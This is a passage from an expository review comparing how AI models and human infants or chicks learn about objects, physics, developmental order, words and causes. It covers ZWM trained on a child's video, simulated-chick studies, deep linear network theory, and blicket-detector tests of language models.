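The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the network needs patches from the second frame mainly to infer what has moved. If a patch from the rim of a cup turns up further to the left, the rest of the cup has probably moved left too. A few patches are enough. Revealing 1% of the second frame cut the error on hidden patches by 65%, and revealing 10% cut it by 90%. Researchers can therefore move a single patch to make the network predict what would happen if part of the scene moved.

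Aw and colleagues turn such predictions into answers in three steps, which they call perturb, compare and aggregate. Suppose the task is to find the outline of a cup in a photograph of a table:

1. *Perturb.* Take a patch from the cup and place it 30 pixels to the right in a second frame that is otherwise hidden. Leave the corners of the picture unchanged, to signal that the camera has not moved. The network fills in the rest. In its training videos the parts of an object usually moved together, so it predicts a picture in which the whole cup has moved and the table has not.
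2. *Compare.* Measure how far each point moved between the original picture and the predicted one. To do this, paint a small white dot on a point in the original, run the network with and without the dot, and find where the two predictions differ most. If a dot on the handle reappears 29 pixels to the right, the handle moved 29 pixels. If a dot on the table reappears where it was, that part of the table did not move.
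3. *Aggregate.* Keep all the points that moved farther than a set threshold. Repeat the procedure for eight directions and combine the results into one outline.

The dot method alone gives optical flow, which is the movement of each point between two frames. It also gives depth when the frames come from two cameras side by side, because nearer points shift more between the frames.

The procedure finds objects by common motion, the same cue that four-month-olds used to connect the two ends of a rod behind a block. The infants needed to see the rod move, but ZWM can outline an object in a single still picture by predicting how the object would move.

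### Results from many children and from one

Aw and colleagues trained ZWM on all 868 hours of BabyView and called the result BabyZWM. They also trained V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3 on the same recordings. These two models have no zero-shot procedure of their own, so for the first three tasks the team matched patches whose internal representations were most similar. The last column gives the best model trained with labels for that task:

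| Task | BabyZWM | V-JEPA 2 | DINOv3 | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical flow (accuracy) | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Which of two points is farther away | 89% | 68% | 73% | 100% |
| Object outlines (overlap with the true outline) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Short physics test | 95% | 37% | – | – |

BabyZWM's lead is large for optical flow but small for outlines. When DINOv3 was given sharper pictures, its overlap rose to 0.52, slightly above BabyZWM's. A model that learns from single images can therefore find outlines about as well as BabyZWM, at least when it has more detail.

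The physics test consists of 100 pairs of photographs in which a hand moves one or two objects on a table, for example by pulling away the lower of two stacked objects or pushing one object into another. The network gets the first photograph and a patch showing where the hand ends up, and predicts the rest of the second photograph. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the second photograph than to the first. This rule is lenient, since a blurred object that has moved most of the way would pass. BabyZWM scored 0.84 on a finer measure, where 0 means that nothing moved and 1 is a perfect match. Its predictions were least accurate for objects that support one another.

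V-JEPA 2's predictions were scored using its own learned representations, so its 37% is not strictly comparable with the other models' scores. But a score below 50% means that its predictions were usually closer to a scene in which nothing had moved than to the correct one. After its normal training on internet video, the same model scored 96%. V-JEPA 2 therefore seems to learn much less from a child's recordings than ZWM does. Because ZWM predicts pixels, this is evidence against Garrido and colleagues' view that models learn physics by predicting latent representations. However, Aw and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 with its default settings, which may not suit such a small dataset.

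The most demanding version of ZWM learned from 132 hours of one child's recordings, made between 9 and 30 months of age. It did about as well as BabyZWM on most tasks. A full training run covers the equivalent of about 950 hours of video, so the model would have seen the recordings roughly seven times, far less repetition than V-JEPA received with 128 hours of instructional video. Aw and colleagues also presented the child's clips once, in order of age, shuffling them only within periods of five minutes, half an hour or a day. This barely affected the results, although neural networks often forget earlier material when they learn in sequence.

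The team also compared the models' internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of people and monkeys. For higher visual areas, training on BabyView instead of large video collections lowered V-JEPA 2's match by 10% and ZWM's by about 2%. This comparison overstates ZWM's advantage, because V-JEPA 2 started from a higher level. After training on BabyView, the ZWM and V-JEPA 2 models closest in size matched the brain almost equally well, at 0.97 and 0.96.

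### Separating the training from the readout

ZWM differs from earlier models both in what it learns and in how researchers read out the answers. To separate the two, Aw and colleagues trained the same network in two other ways, hiding 90% or 45% of both frames instead of most of the second frame only. They then tested each version with their perturbation method and by matching similar patches:

| Hidden in training | Flow: matching | Flow: perturbing | Depth: matching | Depth: perturbing | Outlines: matching | Outlines: perturbing |
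|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of second frame only | 0.53 | 0.62 | 87% | 94% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 90% of both frames | 0.34 | 0.54 | 70% | 72% | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 45% of both frames | 0.13 | 0.48 | 54% | 74% | 0.16 | 0.21 |

ZWM's own combination of training and readout, in the first row, is the best on every task. The training matters more for depth, and the readout matters more for outlines. With the perturbation readout, the version trained with 90% of both frames hidden got only 72% on depth but did almost as well as the standard version on outlines.

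The readout also affects how to interpret other models' failures. Baby V-JEPA 2's low scores could mean that it never learned to follow objects, or that matching patches is a poor test of whether it did. Aw and colleagues say that low scores do not show that these models lack useful representations.

### The order in which ZWM's abilities emerged

The team tested a smaller version of BabyZWM at nine points during training and calculated when each ability had made 50% and 80% of its total improvement:

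| Ability | Share of training to reach 50% | Share of training to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Short physics test | 5.4% | 8.7% |
| Optical flow | 3.6% | 17.4% |
| Object outlines | 12.6% | 69.8% |

A full training run corresponds to about 95 days of waking experience. On that scale, depth took about four days to reach the 80% mark, while object outlines took at least 66 days and were still improving when training ended.

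This is not a reliable developmental sequence. Physics comes before optical flow at the 80% mark but after it at the 50% mark, and the uncertainty for flow at 80% runs from 5% to 64% of training. The order also depends on how hard each test is. ZWM computes depth from optical flow, yet depth appears first. This can happen because the depth test only requires picking the farther of two points, while the flow test requires an accurate position. Aw and colleagues warn that differences in difficulty, scoring and maximum score affect the order. They treat the timings as predictions that researchers could check once infants and models take the same tests.

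### Why the physics results do not conflict

BabyZWM's 95% and the SAYCam model's 50% come from very different tests, so they don't contradict each other. IntPhys 2 requires a model to keep track of things that go out of view. In the short physics test, the model gets one complete photograph and predicts the immediate result of a hand's movement. It does not have to remember anything or recognise an impossible event. These differences can greatly affect a model's score. The version of V-JEPA 2 trained on internet video, for example, does very well on the short test but hardly better than chance on IntPhys 2.

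Aw and colleagues deliberately did not test object permanence. They argue that tests of it mainly measure working memory, so a failure would be weak evidence about a model's grasp of physics. ZWM handles only two frames, so it could not track an object hidden for several seconds anyway. Excluding object permanence makes the test cleaner but omits the concept for which the evidence from infants is strongest. In the drawbridge experiment, infants had to remember the box and also work out that it would stop the screen. BabyZWM shows that a child's video is enough to learn how visible objects move when a hand pushes them, but neither experiment shows whether it is enough to learn that hidden objects still exist.

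The team also ran a small test of whether BabyZWM's predictions account for weight. In 12 scenes, it predicted that a light object would stop against a heavy one, but that a heavy object would push a light one along. Infants show a similar sensitivity to size at about six months. The model's results are only examples, with no overall score.

### Chicks and networks with the same visual input

Researchers can record only part of what a human infant sees, but they can control everything a newly hatched chick sees. In an experiment by Justin Wood, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chicks could choose between this object and an unfamiliar one. They spent more time near the familiar object, even when the screen showed it from one of 11 new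 angles.

For *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2024), Pandey, Lee and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine. They recorded 10,000 pictures from the viewpoint of a moving simulated chick and trained self-supervised networks on them. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles. This is good evidence that experience with one object can be enough, because the viewer's own movements provide many views of it. The comparison isn't perfect, since the team trained a classifier to read out each network's answer, while the chicks showed theirs by walking to one side.

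*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), from the same laboratory, examined whether networks group new objects by shape or by colour. The 16 objects combined four shapes with four colours. Untrained networks grouped them by colour. After training on simulated views from a chamber with one rotating object, the networks grouped them by shape, as chicks do. They did not learn to do this when the simulated chick had little freedom to look around or move, so the variety of views seems to matter more than the number of objects.

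Separating an object from its background has proved harder. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals and Machines* describes artificial chicks that had to learn and act in the virtual chamber themselves. All the real chicks recognised their object against new backgrounds, but none of the artificial chicks did. The SAYCam networks had a similar weakness, although their training data contained many objects.

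### What a successful model shows about innateness

A common argument for innate concepts is that infants' early experience is too sparse and noisy to learn them from. A network that learns a concept from the same experience undermines this argument, but the concept could still be innate in infants, since evolution can supply what an animal could also have learned.

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Ullman, Wood and colleagues (2024) raised some chicks in a virtual world where object permanence was false. These chicks saw thousands of violations and no normal events, yet they behaved as if hidden objects continue to exist, just like chicks raised in a normal world. The team concludes that object permanence develops before hatching, which would make it innate by Spelke's definition, because it already works at the first informative encounter. A network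 that learns only by predicting its input should instead learn to predict the violations. So even if such a network learned object permanence from normal video, it would be a poor model of how chicks acquire it. Human infants could be different, since they develop much more slowly.

ZWM starts with random settings, but its network design, its learning rule and the programs for reading out answers are built in. Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism", the view that these three things are innate and everything else comes from experience. They suggest that evolution could have provided the readout programs as fixed brain circuits, or that children might learn them.

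The readout for outlines is hard to classify as either innate machinery or innate content. It treats an object as whatever moves together when one part moves. The network learned which parts of a scene move together, but people supplied the idea of dividing the scene that way. That idea is close to a principle in Spelke's account of core knowledge, that the parts of an object stay connected as it moves. A defender of core knowledge could therefore accept most of ZWM. Aw and colleagues reply that every readout contains some instructions, including the matching method they used for other models. They are right, and a readout trained on labelled examples gets even more help. ZWM is therefore good evidence against the need for a large store of innate knowledge about objects, but not against the need for a small one.

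Innate structure can also enter a model through the recordings it is trained on. A child turns towards faces, hands and moving things, and the camera turns too. If some of these habits are inborn, the model benefits from them without having them. The experiments with simulated chicks largely avoid this problem because the chicks moved around their chamber at random.

Matching mistakes are better evidence of a shared mechanism than matching successes, because very different learners can reach the same correct answer. In the 2024 chick study, the networks that learned from the order in which pictures appeared did well and badly on the same viewing angles as the chicks. There is no comparable evidence for BabyZWM, which has not been tested on the same tasks as infants.

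## The order in which abilities appear during training

Infants add rules about when one object will support another, one at a time, between about three months and a year, and each incomplete rule leads to predictable mistakes. A network that learned as infants do would acquire the rules in the same order and make the same mistakes. Researchers can track a network's learning in fine detail by saving copies of it throughout training and giving every copy the same test.

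### Two studies with opposite conclusions

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics* (Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz, 2022) reported that a network acquired abilities in the same order as infants. A year later, the same researchers published a fuller study and concluded that the network's order differed from the infants'.

Both studies used a network that keeps a running summary of the video so far, as a list of numbers. The network predicts how the summary will change and corrects the prediction when it receives the next frame. Training reduces

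frame error + β × correction

The frame error measures how badly the network reconstructs each frame from its summary. The correction measures how far a new frame shifts the summary from the predicted one. β sets the weight given to the correction.

For the 2022 paper, the team trained the network on 100,000 simulated videos of two coloured blocks, with β equal to 1. After each epoch (one pass through the training videos), they showed it a possible and an impossible video for each of the four support rules and used the size of the correction as the surprise score. They fitted a straight line to the gap between the two scores over training. The slope was 0.390 for the rule that blocks must touch, 0.261 for the type of contact, 0.170 for the amount of overlap and 0.059 for the shape of the block. Infants acquire the rules in the same order.

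A slope shows how fast the gap grew, not when the network learned the rule. A network could learn two rules at the same time, but violations of one might change more of the picture and so produce a gap four times as large. The line for that rule would then be four times as steep, and the network would appear to have learned it first.

In 2023, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues scored the network differently and tested two hypotheses about development. *Development as optimisation* is the idea that children improve as a network does in training, through many small corrections that reduce error. The team tested this by following one network from epoch to epoch. *Development as growing complexity* is the idea that children can represent more complicated knowledge as they get older. The team tested this by comparing fully trained networks with different values of β. A high β penalises corrections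 more heavily, so the summary can hold less detail, and the team used lower values of β to represent older children.

Each rule now had 80 pairs of videos. The network passed a pair if its error was higher on the impossible video for most frames. It learned three of the four rules by this measure, all at about the same rate. The rule about shape, which infants acquire last, ended with the second-highest score. The results did not support the complexity hypothesis either, since a network with β at 8 performed much like one with β at 1.

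The change in how the team scored learning probably explains much of the disagreement. The networks had the same training objective when β was 1, and the team found only slight differences when they repeated the 2023 support test with the earlier surprise measure. The 2023 result deserves more weight because counting correct pairs does not raise the score for a more visible violation, and because the 2022 paper describes only one pair of test videos per rule.

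The 2023 study also covered occlusion, using videos in which an object passed behind two columns. The columns were separate, joined by a strip at the top, or joined by a strip at the bottom. Infants master these three cases one after another between about two and a half and three and a half months of age, but the network learned them all at about the same time.

The collision videos tested for two mistakes that infants make. Infants at first expect a struck object to move the same distance whatever the sizes involved, and at about eight months they wrongly expect tall objects to stay put. A network that developed the same way should at some point be more surprised by the physically correct video than by the incorrect one, but none was, at any epoch or value of β. This is the study's most convincing evidence of a difference between the networks and infants, because it concerns a specific mistake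 and doesn't depend on when a score crosses a threshold. But as the team points out, infants probably learn about tall objects from walls and furniture, which the training videos did not contain. The networks' failure to make that mistake may therefore be due more to what they saw than to how they learn.

An earlier model, built by Binz and a colleague in 2019, did reproduce the infants' order for support and occlusion. They used a simpler network and two-dimensional scenes, gave the network information about whether the blocks were stable, and varied the complexity of its connections rather than the complexity of its summary. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could not say which of these differences produced the match.

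### Why training can produce stages

Training changes a network in small steps, so one might expect all its abilities to improve smoothly together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain why some can come much earlier than others. They analysed a deep linear network, which is simple enough to solve exactly:

ŷ = W²W¹x

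Here x identifies an item, such as a canary, and ŷ is the network's prediction of the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. W¹ and W² are two layers of weights.

One example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, separates the links between items and their properties into patterns. One pattern distinguishes animals from plants, another birds from fish, and another trees from flowers. Each pattern has a strength, s, and the one for animals and plants is the strongest because it accounts for more of the data.

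Let a be the amount of a pattern that the network has learned, which rises from almost zero to s. Its growth follows

rate of change of a = 2a(s − a) / τ

where τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because the correction to each layer is multiplied by the weights in the other, and both sets of weights start out tiny. It then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. The time a pattern takes to grow from a small starting value ε to within ε of its full strength is

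t = (τ / s) ln(s / ε)

Take τ = 100 epochs and ε = 0.01, with an invented strength of 4 for the broad distinction and 1 for the narrow one. The broad one takes 25 × ln 400, or about 150 epochs. The narrow one takes 100 × ln 100, or about 461. In a network with only one layer, the time is τ ln(s / ε), which hardly depends on the strength:

| Distinction (invented strengths) | Two layers | Learned after 150 epochs | One layer | Learned after 150 epochs |
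|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and plants, s = 4 | 150 epochs | Nearly 100% | 599 epochs | 78% |
| Birds and fish, s = 1 | 461 epochs | 17% | 461 epochs | 78% |

After 150 epochs, the two-layer network separates animals from plants but still treats a canary and a salmon much alike. Someone who tested it then would say it was in a developmental stage. The one-layer network has no such stage because it learns both distinctions together.

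The theory also explains some odd mistakes. Partway through training, the two-layer network predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has learned what the animals have in common before it has learned how birds differ from fish. The error later disappears. Children similarly say that worms have bones, though probably nobody taught them this. One-layer networks never make this kind of error.

This is less certain to carry over to video models, because Saxe and colleagues' network receives each item already identified, along with a list of its properties, while a video model receives only pixels. *Neural networks* (2023) gives some reason for optimism, noting that deep linear networks also describe the learning dynamics of self-supervised methods well.

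If the theory carries over, the order of learning depends on how strongly each pattern appears in the training data, which could help explain the support results. Half of the upper blocks in the training videos for those experiments were L-shaped, so the network received far more evidence about shape than an infant is likely to get and would be unlikely to learn the shape rule last.

### Broad and narrow categories in infants

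Saxe and colleagues cite many studies in which infants and children generally learn broad distinctions before finer ones, as the network does. People learn the name "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin", which seems to contradict this pattern. Saxe and colleagues reply that naming tests usually involve older children, and that some names are more common than others.

Their theory also allows a middle level to come first. If groups such as birds and fish differ sharply enough, the patterns that separate them can be the strongest in the data. This makes the theory harder to test, because it can fit either order. A fair test would measure the patterns in what children see and use them to predict the order before looking at what the children learn.

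The brain scans of two-month-olds don't fully fit a simple broad-to-narrow sequence. The scans already showed narrow groups such as cats, while the broad division between animate and inanimate things was still weak.

### Training in the order of an infant's experience

What infants see changes with age. In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023) tested whether the order of these changes helps a network learn. They used about 40 hours of head-camera video from each of three groups, aged 2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months. The youngest infants can barely control their posture, and the view from their cameras changes slowly. The oldest are starting to walk and are skilled at handling objects.

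Researchers trained VideoMAE on video from infants in three equal stages, either from the youngest age group to the oldest or in reverse. They then used linear readouts to test how well it distinguished actions and the ways a toy can move. The network trained in age order did best and the one trained in reverse did worst, although both had received the same videos. A stronger influence from the most recent videos can't explain this result, because the reverse order ended with video from the youngest infants, which produced the best network after a single stage.

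The advantage of age order seems to come from the slow, simple views of early infancy. Replacing the clips with still frames, or choosing frames with similar numbers of edges from each age group, shrank the gap between the two orders considerably. Age order also helped two other self-supervised methods, but less. It mattered less with longer training, so part of the benefit may be faster learning. For the Zero-shot World Model, presenting one child's recordings in age order made hardly any difference, but those recordings began at nine months, after the slowest period.

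Infants' eyesight also changes. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) imitated this by training a network, for the first 30% of its training, on pictures that gradually went from nearly grey to full colour and from blurred to sharp. This improved its later object recognition and depth judgements. They also report that it behaved like infants on the visual cliff, a glass platform with a visible drop under one side. Infants hesitate to cross the drop once they perceive depth. The resemblance is loose, because the network only had to judge which of two markers was closer in three computer-generated views.

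*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) separates the effects of sharpness, contrast and colour. It measures shape bias, the tendency to classify a picture by its shape when shape and texture conflict. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34. Starting with blurred images and gradually sharpening them raised it only to 0.41, while imitating the development of human contrast sensitivity raised it to 0.73. Combining all three gave 0.85. Blur, which had received most of the attention in earlier research, seems to have little effect by itself.

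These experiments show that the order of the input can affect what a network learns. They mainly compared how well each network performed, so they do not show that its abilities then appear in the same order as an infant's.

### Language models and children

Data on order are much better for early language, because thousands of parents have reported which words their children say at each age. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes the usual measure, a word's age of acquisition, as the age at which half of children say the word.

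Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, on three collections of text and compared the order in which the models learned 305 words with the order in which children learn them. Across nine measures of when a model had learned a word, the correlation between the two orders never exceeded 0.31, even for models trained only on speech to children. The models tended to learn frequent words first, while children tended to learn words for concrete things first. In models trained on the largest collection, frequency alone explained 61% of the variation in order on one standard measure. In children, frequency explained less than 1% and concreteness explained 26%.

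The order appears to match better for grammar. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from different starting weights and compared them with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to 6 years. The children first produced simple sentences, then questions, then relative clauses such as "the boy that I saw". Of the 48 models, 46 learned three corresponding skills in the same order.

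Those 46 matches are much weaker evidence than they seem, because all the models had the same design, learned from the same Wikipedia text, and tended to acquire many other skills in a similar order too. The result is therefore closer to one match than to 46, and three skills in random order would match the children's order one time in six.

The models had also not fully learned the last skill. The test was whether a model preferred a verb that agreed with its subject. On relative clauses, the models did no better than chance when another noun near the verb differed in number from the subject. They had apparently matched the verb to the nearest noun, which often gives the right answer.

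Whether meaning or grammar comes first depends partly on the training text. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026), models trained on speech addressed to children reached almost 80% on a test of verb meaning after one epoch, but were still under 60% on grammar. In models trained on Wikipedia, the two abilities developed much more closely together.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, compared how fast learning speeds up instead of which words come first. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

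(age)^κ

If κ is 1, an hour of hearing language adds the same amount at any age. If κ is higher, later hours add more. Across five datasets covering 1,841 children, estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 2,000 when κ is 11, compared with 2 when κ is 1. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was about 1, with the amount of training text used in place of age.

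Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and that children use the words they know to work out new ones. Some of the acceleration could also come from learning to speak, because the parents reported only the words their children said. The comparison is still one of the fairest available because it estimates the same quantity for children and models.

### Why order is hard to compare

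The choice of threshold can change the order in which skills appear to be learned. In one analysis, Evanson and colleagues counted a skill as learned when a model reached 90% of its own final accuracy. If a model ends at 55% on a test where guessing gives 50%, the threshold is 49.5%, so the model passes while it is still guessing. A skill that it barely learns can then appear to come first. By this rule, agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills the models learned. When the team instead required more than 55% accuracy on each skill, agreement in simple sentences came first of the three skills they compared with children's.

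A threshold can also make gradual learning look sudden. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a dispute over whether language models really acquire abilities abruptly. Some researchers attribute the jumps to scores such as accuracy, which may not change until a model's answers are almost right. Others have found jumps with continuous measures too.

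Differences in test difficulty cause similar problems. Scores on an easy test reach their maximum early and can't show later improvement, while a hard test may miss an ability that is already present. Differences in difficulty are probably why depth appeared before motion in the Zero-shot World Model, and they also affect the ages at which infants are reported to acquire abilities.

The data on children's skills are also much sparser. Evanson and colleagues could test their models every 100 training steps, and found that all three grammatical skills improved from the start, at different speeds. They had only one speech sample from each child, with about 150 utterances on average. A child who understood relative clauses but didn't use one in the sample counted as not having learned them. With so few observations, skills that develop in parallel can appear to develop one after another.

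Finally, researchers can compare the order in which abilities appear in networks and infants, but the number of training steps between two abilities has no obvious equivalent in months. A network may go through the same videos many times in random order, while an infant's eyes, memory and body change between experiences.

### What a matched test would need

Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, writes that any simulation of infant learning has to specify the environment, the learner, and how its results will be compared with those of real infants. The 2023 support study specified all three, but its environment was very unlike an infant's.

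A better version would train networks on home video, in the order in which the children experienced it, and record how often the video shows each kind of support. Infants and networks would then watch the same test events. These would need to test each rule at several levels of difficulty, for example with a tenth, a third or two thirds of a box's base on the platform, so that the order in which the rules appear would not depend on one unusually easy video. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* takes a similar approach to object recognition, testing toddlers and models on realistic, blurred and silhouetted versions of common objects.

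Researchers should also score networks and infants the same way. Infant studies usually report whether a group looked longer at one event, so researchers could train a group of networks from different starting weights and look for a reliable difference across the group. They should choose the threshold in advance and check whether other reasonable thresholds give the same order of abilities.

Even then, a matching order would be fairly weak evidence. Four rules can be learned in 24 orders, so a random order would match the infants' about 4% of the time, and two very different learners might both start with the easiest rule. It would be more convincing if the networks also made the infants' mistakes, such as expecting a tall box to stay put when something hits it. It would be more convincing still if they made them only when their training video included walls and furniture, from which infants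 seem to learn this expectation.

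## Learning about causes by watching and by acting

Most of the models described so far learn only by watching. Whether that is enough to learn about causes depends on which of at least three abilities "causal understanding" refers to. Suppose a red ball rolls up to a blue ball and the blue ball moves off.

- *Causal perception* is seeing that the red ball made the blue ball move, and that the blue ball didn't just happen to leave at that moment.
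- *Predicting an intervention* is knowing what would follow if someone changed the scene, for example by stopping the red ball before it arrived.
- *Experimenting* is choosing to stop the red ball in order to find out whether the blue ball's movement depends on it.

The six-month-olds' stronger reaction to a reversed launch is evidence of causal perception, but the experiment did not test the other two abilities.

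### Why watching can leave the cause open

A film could show the two balls on a table. In half the clips, the red ball rolls up to the blue ball and the blue ball moves off. In the other half, neither moves. Two mechanisms could produce this film. In one, the red ball pushes the blue ball. In the other, the red ball is too light to push anything, and a hidden motor under the table uses magnets to move the red ball and then the blue one. The motor runs in half the clips.

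| | Red pushes blue | Hidden motor |
|---|---|---|
| Film: red arrives and blue moves | 50% of clips | 50% of clips |
| Film: neither moves | 50% of clips | 50% of clips |
| Blue moves when a person rolls red up to it | 100% | 50% |
| Blue moves when a person holds red back | 0% | 50% |

In standard notation, P(blue moves | red arrives) is 1 for both mechanisms. But P(blue moves | do(red arrives)), the probability that blue moves when someone makes red arrive, is 1 for the push and 0.5 for the motor. More film of the same kind would not help distinguish the mechanisms, and a network could predict every frame perfectly without being able to tell them apart.

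Ordinary video is usually more informative than this, partly because it shows people acting on things. If a child in the film rolls the red ball at times unrelated to the motor, a viewer can learn from these interventions whether the blue ball moves 100% or 50% of the time. This fails if the child always waits for the motor's hum before rolling the ball, or if the viewer can't tell that the child started the movement.

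Watching can teach a learner how to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network only to imitate recordings of an expert. Each recording involved a new system of five variables. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. In the recordings, variable D never influenced E. The researchers then let the network act on systems in which D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the new link and earned close to the maximum reward.

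The network still had to intervene during the test, since observing the new system was not enough. Its training data were also much tidier than video, because they listed every action and the value of every variable. But the result shows that a learner can acquire a method of experimenting from observation.

### Tests of video models

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YoCausal*, adapted the reversed-launch experiment to 13 models that generate video. They played 1,232 real videos forwards and backwards, added the same noise to both versions, and measured how badly each model removed it. A larger error counted as more surprise. The main score, R, is the share of videos for which the reversed version was more surprising. Reversal can look odd for reasons unrelated to causes, so the team also calculated

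causal difference = R(videos with a clear cause and effect) − R(other videos)

Several models scored above the 50% expected from guessing on R, but people did better overall. Some of the models best at detecting reversal, including LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo, had low causal differences, so telling which way time runs is not the same as causal perception.

A high causal difference is also weaker evidence than the infant result, because Xie and colleagues compared different videos, while the infants' two films were identical except for a half-second delay. A shattering vase may look stranger in reverse than a cruising car simply because more of the picture changes.

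Tests of interventions often ask counterfactual questions. In CLEVRER, which Kexin Yi and colleagues released in 2020, models watch simulated collisions and answer questions such as what would have happened without a particular object. Models of that time described the collisions well but did poorly on these questions. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023) used drawings of two colliding balls, based on Michotte's displays, to ask whether ball A went through a gate and whether it would have done so without hitting ball B.

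*CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) uses "counterfactual" in a different sense. Its benchmark gives a model the start of a video of a fall, a collision or an object passing behind another, and the model generates the rest. The researchers then change the camera angle, the setting, the type of object or its appearance. A generated video succeeds only if it passes separate checks on motion, appearance, shape, background and physical plausibility.

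The best model, MiniMax-H3, succeeded on 36% of videos, and Cosmos3-Super reached 30% when given the first five frames. Changing the camera angle greatly affected the quality of every model's videos even though the physics stayed the same, which is a failure of constancy. This is weaker evidence about the models' grasp of causes, because the benchmark never removes a cause, such as the striking ball in a collision. Some failures were purely visual. Cosmos3-Super scored 0.92 out of 1 for physical plausibility, but the objects' appearance drifted too much in about half of its fall and collision videos.

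### The blicket detector

In 2000, Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced a test of causal learning that works with both children and language models. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it, and the learner has to find out which objects are blickets. Under the "any" rule, one blicket is enough to light the machine, while the "all" rule requires every blicket to be on it.

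The test makes it possible to measure how good an experiment is. With four objects and at least one blicket, there are 15 possible sets of blickets and two rules, so 30 hypotheses. A test that reduces the number of hypotheses from N₁ to N₂ provides

information gained = log₂(N₁ / N₂) bits

Testing one object leaves 9 hypotheses if the machine lights up and 21 if it doesn't. If all 30 are equally likely, this test gains 0.88 bits of information on average. Testing two objects together leaves 15 hypotheses either way, which gains 1 bit, so it is the better first experiment.

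In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 children aged four and five explore a virtual machine with three objects. The children made it light up within 12 to 24 seconds on average, but kept experimenting for about three minutes. Those who had first seen demonstrations of both rules tried about 5.4 of the seven possible combinations, compared with 3.8 for the others. The children identified blickets better than chance, though not perfectly. They also repeated combinations and changed the order in which they placed the objects. These extra tests would be unnecessary if the machine could only follow one of the two rules, but they make sense if it might be unreliable or sensitive to order.

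Earlier studies had found that four-year-olds accept the "all" rule when the evidence supports it, while adults tend to assume the "any" rule. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the test into a text game and found the adult pattern in language models. The models did worse on the "all" rule, especially with eight objects. Most still made mistakes when the researchers gave them results from a program that always chose the most informative test, so their own poor choice of experiments was only part of the problem.

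That program found the blickets equally well under both rules, because the rules are mirror images. Under the "any" rule, a quick way to find them is to add objects one at a time to an empty machine, and under the "all" rule, it is to remove objects one at a time from a full machine. Starting with single objects therefore makes the "all" rule harder for learners.

More recent models do much better. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and six language models four objects and let them choose their own tests. An answer was correct only if it gave both the rule and the exact set of blickets:

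| Learner | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 100% | 92% |
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| gpt-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 79% | 42% |
| deepseek-reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| deepseek-chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5 was more accurate than the average adult on the "all" rule and, when it succeeded, needed slightly fewer tests. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fall short of the top human performers on this rule, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

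The study also compared acting with watching by having each adult in a second group watch the tests that one of the active adults had chosen. Both groups saw the same evidence, but under the "all" rule, 69% of the active adults identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests, and only 12% succeeded. The team concludes that people need to see the outcomes of their own choices, but the mismatch between the proposed tests and the results may also have confused the third group.

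Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the standard task every time under both rules. They then changed the rule without warning after three successes. The model, with no added software to guide it, was right in 87% of 110 runs. Most of its errors came from answering right after the change, before it had seen any sign of it. When it saw contrary evidence, it found the new rule in 79 of 81 runs. It did worse when the new rule required three objects together, or when the machine worked only 70% of the time.

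These scores may partly reflect familiarity with the test. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of training tasks for language models, includes blicket puzzles, and the training text for most models probably describes the original experiments. Less familiar tests are more informative. In *CausalGame*, a 2026 benchmark, an AI agent designs drones and runs small experiments. The data are misleading, like the early evidence that high altitude protected people from cholera, which was actually caused by contaminated water at lower altitudes. All 29 language-model agents consistently failed to recover the causal relationships. Finding causes in a small, closed puzzle is thus much easier for these models than noticing that something outside the puzzle, like the motor under the table, could explain the results.

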